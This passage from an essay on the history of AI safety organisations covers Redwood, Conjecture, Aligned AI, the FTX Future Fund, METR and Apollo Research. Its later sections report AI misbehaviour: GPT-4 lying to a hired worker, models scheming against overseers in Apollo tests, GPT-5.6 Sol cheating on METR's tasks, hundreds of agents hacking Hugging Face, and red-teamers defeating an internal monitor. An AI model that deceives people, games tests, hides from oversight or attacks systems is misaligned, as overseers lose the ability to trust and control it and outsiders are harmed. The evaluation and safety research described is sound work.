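By late 2022, Redwood was also working on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which might reveal failures that attacks from outside miss. Researchers in this field often claimed to know which parts of a network perform a task, but they tested such claims in different ways and relied heavily on their own judgement. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test based on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. If an explanation implies that some activations don't matter, or are interchangeable, swapping them should leave the network's performance intact.

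Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant.

If the network is now given 5, 6 and 7, then under the researcher's explanation A's activation could equally well come from a run on 8, 0 and 4, because 5 and 8 both pass A's check. B's activation could not come from that run, because 6 passes B's check and 0 does not. C's activation could come from any run. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network, choosing at random from the replacements the explanation allows. If A also relies on the third number, some swaps will give it the wrong information and performance may fall.

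Redwood expressed the result as the share of performance recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_normal)

Here L_normal is the network's usual error, L_scrubbed is its error after the swaps, and L_random is its error when researchers shuffle the correct answers. A score of 100% means the swaps did not increase the error.

Many earlier tests had set a component's activation to zero. This can put the network into a state it never normally enters, and performance may drop for that reason alone. An activation taken from another input stays within the usual range but carries no information about the current input, apart from what the explanation says should be the same.

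Redwood tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. An explanation of which components did which checks, and how some of them worked, recovered 88% of the network's performance. A more detailed version recovered only 72%, so some of the detail was wrong or incomplete.

Redwood also tested a popular account of "induction", in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time it sees A. A simple version of this account recovered 35% of performance in a small language model. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised the figure to 86%.

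A high score does not prove that an explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score well while leaving out a part of the network that sometimes works against the behaviour. Low scores are hard to interpret too, and one of the researchers said a few months later that he was "pretty confused" about what the numbers meant.

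Redwood abandoned interpretability within months. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris said that the project's main contribution had been negative results, and that he was glad those results had persuaded the team to stop. He doubted that anyone could give a very faithful explanation of what happens inside any model larger than a toy model. He wanted researchers to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with some further task, such as detecting that a model has tampered with a measurement. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models, where an existing explanation of modular arithmetic had held up. This supports causal scrubbing but doesn't address Shlegeris's doubt about larger models.

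### The 2023 critique of Redwood

By March 2023, Redwood had dropped or was winding down both of its main lines of research. That month, a small anonymous group that included two technical safety researchers published a long critique of Redwood. It had received about $21 million, a third of it for Constellation, a shared office it ran in Berkeley. The critics thought Redwood had too little to show for the money. Academic conferences had accepted two of its papers, but much of its other work was unpublished or appeared only on forums outside the academic mainstream. The critics considered Redwood's best paper no more impressive than one by two doctoral students.

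They blamed much of this on inexperience. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Redwood had grown fast, changed direction more than once and lost about ten people. The failure of the injury project did not surprise them, because researchers had tried for almost a decade to defend image classifiers against similar attacks, with little success. They also reported burnout and abrupt dismissals, relying partly on private conversations that outsiders could not check. Redwood disputed their claim that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority.

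Thomas conceded that output was too low, in substantial part because Redwood had lacked the right structure and solid enough management. He expected most of its value to come from producing more research per dollar in future.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, defended its choice of the injury project. He argued that almost any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight, though he agreed that Redwood should have started with a simpler task. He also rated Shlegeris on a par with research scientists at a top university, which led some of the critics to revise their opinion of him. A member of ARC's evaluations team said that Redwood's training courses and other outreach had been that team's largest single source of new staff.

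The critics also questioned Redwood's ties to its main funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation. The critics also described personal relationships between people at the two organisations. One reader was surprised that Thomas had not responded to this point or the one about senior staff. The critics did not show that these ties had changed any grant. But outsiders could not see Redwood's unpublished work, as Open Philanthropy could, so they had difficulty judging whether the grants were justified.

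### Both organisations in 2026

Redwood now works on ways to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. According to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, Shlegeris is now chief executive, and the nonprofit advises governments and AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute among those working on the same problem.

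FAR.AI remains a nonprofit and still combines research with events and a shared office. Much of its research now concerns language models. In a 2025 paper, Chris Cundy and Gleave found that using a lie detector to help train a model may make the model more honest, or may teach it to evade the detector.

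## 2022: alignment start-ups with investors, and the collapse of FTX

ARC, Redwood and FAR.AI all chose to be nonprofits and relied heavily on donations. In early 2022 two new groups, Conjecture in London and Aligned AI in Oxford, launched as companies. That February, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving alignment researchers so much money that investors seemed less necessary, but FTX was bankrupt by November.

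### Why start a company?

In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture's founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, wrote that they had considered several options and thought a for-profit company that sold products was the best one, because it could raise money quickly. They expected that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission, and to give researchers enough security to develop an idea over several years. A charity funded by one- or two-year grants can't easily offer researchers that security.

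Revenue could make a company even more independent, since a company that covers its costs needs neither investors nor foundations. Products might also test ideas, because customers who pay for a reliable system notice when it fails. But customers notice only visible failures, so products are a better test for ordinary mistakes than for scheming.

Conjecture had not settled on a product when it launched. It mentioned interpretability tools, subscription software and access to useful models as possibilities. The founders did not intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities and did not think making a profit would require it.

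In June 2023, the anonymous critics who had written about Redwood wrote about Conjecture and described how that might change. In their scenario, an alignment company finds a product that sells, and a competitor copies it using a stronger model from OpenAI. The alignment company must then either train a stronger model itself, which adds to the race, or rent one, which sends its revenue to a frontier developer. Even a product nobody copied could draw more investment into AI in general.

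Conjecture's main protection against pressure from investors was founder control. The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only board seat. They told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. This stopped investors from ordering a change of direction, but they could still decline to put in more money, and control would be of little use if the company couldn't pay its staff. It also left nobody to overrule the founders if they themselves lost interest in safety. The critics suggested handing the voting power, but not the financial stake, to an outside board once investment passed some threshold.

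Small start-ups face the same choices. One that came out of an alignment training programme in 2024 spent much of early 2025 applying for grants without success, then took $125,000 from an investor. In early 2026, during the company's last months, its founder was trying to finish an app and set a record on a benchmark of AI research ability. Both goals may have been sensible for a company short of money, but a record on that benchmark is an advance in capabilities.

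### Conjecture's first research

Conjecture began in late 2021 with four people and had at least 22 by 2023. It raised about $10 million in 2022. Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, which was known for releasing large language models for anyone to use.

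Conjecture, by contrast, kept its work secret by default. When a reader asked about the change, Leahy answered that serious alignment work on current kinds of models was almost certain to turn up ideas for making them more capable. Nobody can take back an idea once it has spread, so he wanted every disclosure to be deliberate. He planned to ask outside alignment researchers what Conjecture should publish.

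The policy that followed in July 2022 split the company into projects whose details other staff might not know, and only Leahy had access to all of them. The critics accepted that such secrecy might do some good, but pointed out that staff would struggle to tell whether the company as a whole was reducing risk or adding to it. Worries about safety created this pressure towards secrecy, so a nonprofit doing the same research would face it too.

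Conjecture's best-received publication was an essay on "simulators" by two people who wrote under the name janus. A language model learns to continue text of every kind, including the words of doctors, liars and fictional robots. Janus argued that researchers should distinguish the model, which can simulate many characters, from the character it is simulating at a given moment. On this view, asking whether the model is honest makes little sense without specifying the character.

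The critics thought this helped newcomers but added little to what most people working on language models already believed. They liked the end of the essay less, where janus speculated, with some confidence but no evidence, about what a model would do if it took on the character of a superintelligent AI. Conjecture later agreed that it had put too much effort into the essay.

Conjecture's interpretability work has held up better. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't learn what the network represents by examining neurons one at a time. In late 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues there tried training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a larger set of components. The training penalises the autoencoder for using many components at once, in the hope that each component will stand for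 one recognisable thing.

In 2023 the critics judged that all of Conjecture's research combined fell below the standard of a workshop paper. That looks too harsh now, because sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture had worked on, became one of the most widely used tools in interpretability within about two years, though other groups, including Anthropic, did most of the work behind that. One commenter objected at the time that Conjecture was deliberately publishing rough results from short projects in the hope that one of them would matter. The critics replied that they could judge an organisation only by its output, and that $10 million and twenty people was a lot to commit on speculation.

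### Cognitive emulation

By then Conjecture had changed direction, announcing a new main proposal, *cognitive emulation*, in February 2023. According to a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, the aim was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", where an AGI is an AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Conjecture thought such systems would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI, and a useful step towards one.

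Cognitive emulation aims to build a system from parts whose reasoning stays within human-like limits that people can check. If an engineer asked whether a bridge design was safe, a large model might give the right answer for reasons nobody can follow. A cognitive emulation would list the loads, calculate the stress on each beam and compare the results with the strength of steel, and the engineer could inspect each step. Its developers should also be able to say in advance what it cannot do.

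Conjecture wanted to avoid depending on a model with knowledge people lack, whereas ARC wanted to get honest reports from one. Conjecture's approach avoids much of the ELK problem but probably makes the system less capable. ARC's AlphaFold example suggests that a system restricted to steps people can follow may do worse than an ordinary trained network, and a developer who cares only about results will use the network. Cognitive emulation therefore seems to need either tasks for which human-like reasoning is good enough or rules that stop others from building stronger systems.

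Outsiders could not tell how far Conjecture got, because it withheld the details under its secrecy policy. Readers asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan, but had received no answer by June 2023. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Sharkey, who later helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming.

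Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, was a speech-to-text tool released in early 2023. The critics estimated that a third of the team was working on products. They thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no careful comparison. It also had several established competitors. A transcription service seems unlikely to have taught Conjecture much about cognitive emulation, so Verbalize did little to show whether building products is a way to test ideas.

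### The dispute over Conjecture, and its turn to politics

The critics advised people to work almost anywhere else in AI safety, and advised donors to wait until Conjecture had better research and stronger governance. Their most serious charge was that Leahy told different people different things. One experienced researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main concern was safety. The critics kept their sources confidential, so readers could not check this account. If the account is accurate, it shows how choosing investors who don't share a company's mission may tempt founders to describe the company differently to them.

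Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece". It agreed that its research output had been weak, and had already said so publicly. But it complained that the critics had focused on old plans and barely engaged with new ones. It also said that most of the material came from confidential discussions with FTX's grant-makers in August 2022. The critics denied this and said that over 90% of the post was based on public information and their own impressions.

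Conjecture said the critics were blaming the wrong company for the AI race. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban. The critics agreed that Conjecture had contributed much less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic had. But this did not answer their question about how Conjecture would balance profit against safety as it grew.

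Lack of money may have mattered more than either side's arguments. Conjecture was founded partly to escape dependence on a few donors. According to the critics, it still tried to raise a large second round from much the same circle, namely investors connected to effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and has supplied much of the funding for alignment. The round largely failed, and Conjecture turned towards ordinary venture capital. Its growth slowed in 2023.

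Leahy was meanwhile becoming better known as a campaigner than as a researcher. He spoke often to journalists and British policymakers, took part in the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and testified before Canada's House of Commons. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. It is less clear what remains of Conjecture without him. His move fits the logic of cognitive emulation, since a ban on stronger systems would remove the competitors that approach was likely to lose to.

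### Aligned AI and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a senior researcher at FHI, founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation. Aligned AI had one line of research, whereas Conjecture started with several. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong (2022) argued that the central problem of alignment is how an AI should extend what it has learned about human values to situations unlike its training. He thought solving this was necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. The problem appealed to him partly because progress on it would be useful in general, so a single error would not make all the work worthless.

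Armstrong's method is called concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation when the concept is a human value. It starts from the fact that training data often fit more than one rule. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, other researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent could have learned "reach the coin" or "go right". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

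*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* sets out a plan in which the AI first keeps every interpretation of its training that fits the data, and then chooses a safe one. The company's first test problem used pictures of lions in deserts and huskies in snow. A rule that sorts these pictures by animal gives the same labels as one that sorts them by background, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either. The two rules differ on a picture of a lion in snow, which the first would label "lion" and the second "husky".

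A developer can recover both rules by collecting unlabelled pictures in which animals and backgrounds are mixed. The developer trains two classifiers that must both get the original labels right, and rewards them for disagreeing about the new pictures. Ordinary training would have produced one classifier and given no sign that another rule also fit the labels. A person can then identify the intended rule by labelling a single picture of a lion in the snow. In the coin game, the agent may not have to choose between the rules, since it can collect the coin and then carry on to the right.

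The choice is harder with human values. Armstrong gave the example of an AI that learns about happiness from videos of happy people. It might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more such videos, and the second reading may fit its training better. He thought the AI would be safer if it pursued both goals.

ELK is a difficult case for this, because ARC's two reporters are also two readings of the same data. Concept extrapolation might produce both readings, which would be real progress, but people can't then label the case that separates them. There may also be thousands of readings. "Almost sufficient" seems too strong unless the second step is much easier than it looks.

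A reader of the founding post complained that Armstrong spoke of an exciting development without explaining what it was. In a result the company published in 2023, Armstrong, Gorman and colleagues reported that their agent could pursue the coin in CoinRun after the coin's position changed, without receiving any new reward information. This shows that the method can work in a simple game where the two readings are easy to tell apart, but it is little evidence that the method would work for human values. EA Forum's page on the company, last edited in May 2025, still described it as working on value extrapolation. It is unclear whether the company has found many paying customers for the method.

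### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave money through the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund opened in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Not all of this was for AI, but even $100 million was more than ten times what MIRI spent in 2020.

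By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, including $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant that people could supervise step by step, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's group at Cornell to work on alignment theory. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly on AI.

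Unusually, the fund gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they believed in. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Regrantors picked 60 of the 76 AI grants. The staff thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects regrantors found. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the regranting relied on a fairly small number of active ones.

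The system found people quickly, but every grant still relied on the same fortune. On 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

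Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. In an American bankruptcy, the failed company's estate can try to recover payments made shortly before the filing. On grounds that are harder to prove, it can go back two years, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within those two years. A charity that sent the money back without a formal release might face a second demand later. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never received what the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

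ARC had received $1.25 million. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it knew how to return it. In 2024 ARC reported that it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate.

ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was more complex for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. Open Philanthropy, another ARC supporter, recommended a grant of $1.25 million over two years in November 2022, the same amount as the FTX grant, though this may be a coincidence.

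*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts FTX's investment in Anthropic at $500 million, far more than the Future Fund had given to all AI projects by June 2022. Anthropic had given shares in exchange, so FTX's bankruptcy estate could recover money by selling them, which it did in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the cash it had raised. This is an advantage of selling shares over accepting grants, but it is available only to organisations with something investors want to own.

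The collapse removed nonprofits' most important new alternative to Open Philanthropy, which paused most new grants in this area while it reconsidered its standards. Regranting continued on a much smaller scale. In 2023 the charity Manifund, an offshoot of a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million, started a regranting programme with about $2 million from other donors.

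## 2022–2026: testing models becomes a separate job at METR and Apollo Research

In 2022, while Christiano was still working on ELK, ARC hired Beth Barnes from OpenAI to start a team to test existing models. ARC's theoretical work might take many years, and companies would keep releasing stronger models in the meantime, so Barnes's team, called ARC Evals, wanted to give early warning if one of them became dangerous. This was an odd project for a small theory group, since the vault problem didn't depend on what the latest chatbot could do.

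An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. ARC Evals began by testing what models can do, particularly a group of abilities it called autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with these abilities could acquire money or computing power, copy itself to other machines and deal with obstacles. Its developer might then be unable to switch it off, so what it was trying to do would matter a great deal.

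### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. ARC concluded in March 2023 that the versions it had tested did not appear able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down. It had not been able to train the models further for the tests, and such training might have made them more capable.

Most people heard about only one episode, which OpenAI described in its documentation for GPT-4. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it was a person with impaired vision.

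An ARC researcher supervised the exercise, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because GPT-4 could not use a browser. Many retellings nevertheless described an AI that decided to hire a human and did so by itself. GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that the model would sometimes deceive a stranger to finish a task, but poor evidence that it could carry out such a plan unaided, which was what ARC wanted to know. The team later said that the excerpt had received more attention than they expected.

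Its first full study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, came out in August 2023. The researchers built four simple agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to software that let them take actions, such as running commands on a computer. They gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to installing a language model on a new server.

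The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more tasks than an earlier version. OpenAI had not trained it for these tasks, so a developer that tests an early version and then continues ordinary training may release a noticeably more capable model than the one it tested.

Kinniment and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the models were safe. Better software around the model, or further training, could have produced stronger agents, and they did not think their tests could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models. Capability tests in general are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because an agent that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt.

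### From ARC Evals to METR

By then ARC's two groups had little in common. Christiano remained focused on theory, while Barnes's team needed engineers and regular dealings with AI companies. In its announcements, excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, the team wrote that ARC's role was to "incubate" exploratory work on independent evaluation. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

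METR says its job is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and to publish the evidence. Its funding comes mostly from donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its tests and also uses for its own research and engineering. Its funding rules make it less dependent on the companies, but its work would still be harder if a developer withdrew this free use.

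Refusing payment also makes it harder for METR to recruit staff. Barnes has written that developers' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex and depend on details of the models' training. METR needs people who can follow those arguments, and it must compete with the developers to hire them.

After the split was announced but before it took effect, the team published its account of *responsible scaling policies*. Under such a policy, a developer measures what its models can do and commits in advance to stronger safeguards once they reach certain levels of capability. For example, the developer might promise that if a model can copy itself to other machines, it will protect the model's weights against theft by a well-funded criminal group before continuing with that model. Such policies are attractive because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous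 can still agree on what to do if it does.

METR says that it prototyped this approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. By February 2025 it listed published policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can change the policy later. METR had no power to enforce the policies. In 2024 it said publicly that its work with developers had been informal and that it had no formal arrangement to audit anyone.

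### The time horizon

A policy based on measured ability needs a good measurement, but scores on ordinary tests are hard to interpret. If a model's score on a set of programming puzzles rises from 60% to 70%, it is still unclear what work the model can now do. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced a measure that is easier to understand. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

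To find it, METR pays experts to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. Suppose the fitted curve for some model looks like this:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
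| 8 hours | 10% |

The model's 50% time horizon is two hours. On this curve, the odds of success fall to a third each time the task length doubles, so the model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 50 minutes. Real curves are often flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

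A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on average about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in a fraction of that time. Its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

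*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Forecasters were quick to use the trend because it seemed to show when AI could do a month's work. But nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

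Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to treat a straight line on METR's chart as a steady rate of progress.

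More immediately, METR began to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

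| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may well be right, but the time horizon was meant to reduce the need for such judgements.

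METR released a new version of its task set in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are partly estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

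### Apollo Research and scheming

METR mostly tested what models were capable of doing, while Apollo Research tested whether they would deceive the people in charge of them. Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and others founded Apollo in London in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of the charity Rethink Priorities. It appears to have started converting into a public benefit corporation in early 2026, which would let it take investment.

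Apollo mainly studies scheming. Ordinary tests can miss it, so Apollo's researchers construct situations in which a model could gain from deception and check whether it deceives. In a 2024 study, they gave each of six leading models a goal that it could advance by deceiving its overseers. Five of the six did so in at least one test. Some of the instructions told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the study showed that these models were able to scheme, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether they had harmful goals of their own.

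In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could reduce this behaviour. They measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI trained two of its models to recall a short set of rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training:

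| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a roughly thirtyfold reduction, in situations the models had not trained on. The remaining rate for o3 is one case in 250. The researchers designed the tests to tempt the models, so neither figure measures how often covert actions occur in normal use.

At least part of the drop may also be explained by the models recognizing that they were being tested. These models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and they sometimes remarked there that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test than if they did not. Continued training also made the remarks more common, whether or not it included the rules against covert action.

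So the trained models may have become more honest, or better at noticing when their honesty was being checked, or both. As with ARC's two reporters, we can't tell which from the scores alone. Apollo made some progress because the models wrote down their suspicions, but future models may not.

GPT-5.6 Sol also showed considerable awareness of being tested. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might become more worried if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers who see only the finished model cannot tell whether this has happened. They would need to know what happened in training and how the developer monitors its models in daily use.

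### Evaluators inside the companies

That kind of access became much more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, worked at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research.

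Investigators found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, rather than the one or two previously believed responsible (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to work out how to pass a hacking test, which looks more like very large-scale reward hacking than a plan to seize power. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

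Six days is a short time to understand why hundreds of agents misbehaved. According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

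On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. METR's largest piece of work inside Anthropic had begun a month earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates it from 12 August to 29 October and says METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

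METR studied how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR was right to give these answers little weight, because its earlier randomised trial, mentioned in its *Why donate?*, had found that experienced programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them.

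The evaluators' findings seem to have differed from their expectations. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Readers could not check the result, however. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, Infobae reported, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and an evaluator worried about a race between developers might agree, but the removals left the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

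One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. METR announced in October that the pair had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These tests are useful because they can lead directly to repairs.

Each of these visits lasted days, weeks or months, and none gave the evaluators power to stop a release. METR had earlier made the same point about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account of that test. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions because of their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. Whether any outside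 body can be independent on such terms is part of a wider dispute about where alignment research belongs.

### Does measuring danger make AI safer?

Evaluating a model does not change it. A critic could fairly complain that METR has spent years measuring how capable AI systems are without making progress on alignment, that is, on getting those systems to try to do what people intend. Evaluations might even do harm if a developer treats a good result as permission to go faster, or if good researchers work on tests instead of remedies.

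In June 2026, METR said it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capability because limited ability still did more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. It expected alignment to matter more as models improved, and its methods have already moved toward assessing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse a developer's incidents, whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, and whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected.

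Apollo's study with OpenAI is a better answer, because the test was part of the attempted remedy. Without a measure of covert actions, OpenAI could not have known whether its training had any effect, and without Apollo's check on the models' reasoning, it might have accepted the whole reduction as real. Without such checks, a team can announce a success that it would have qualified after a harder test, as Redwood did with its injury project.

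This answers the charge that evaluation is irrelevant to alignment. It is less help when a test finds a danger, because METR can publish its opinion but only the developer can decide whether to slow down. After METR's November report, Cotra wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own scaling policy.

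## 2022–2025: ARC turns to heuristic arguments

By late 2022, ARC had moved away from trying to train an honest reporter, the component meant to answer questions about the vault. Every penalty and consistency check it had tried on paper still allowed a reporter that told people what they would have believed anyway. ARC began to study why the predictor produced its outputs instead. If researchers could explain why a model normally behaves well, they might notice when an equally good-looking output arose for a different reason, even one they had not anticipated.

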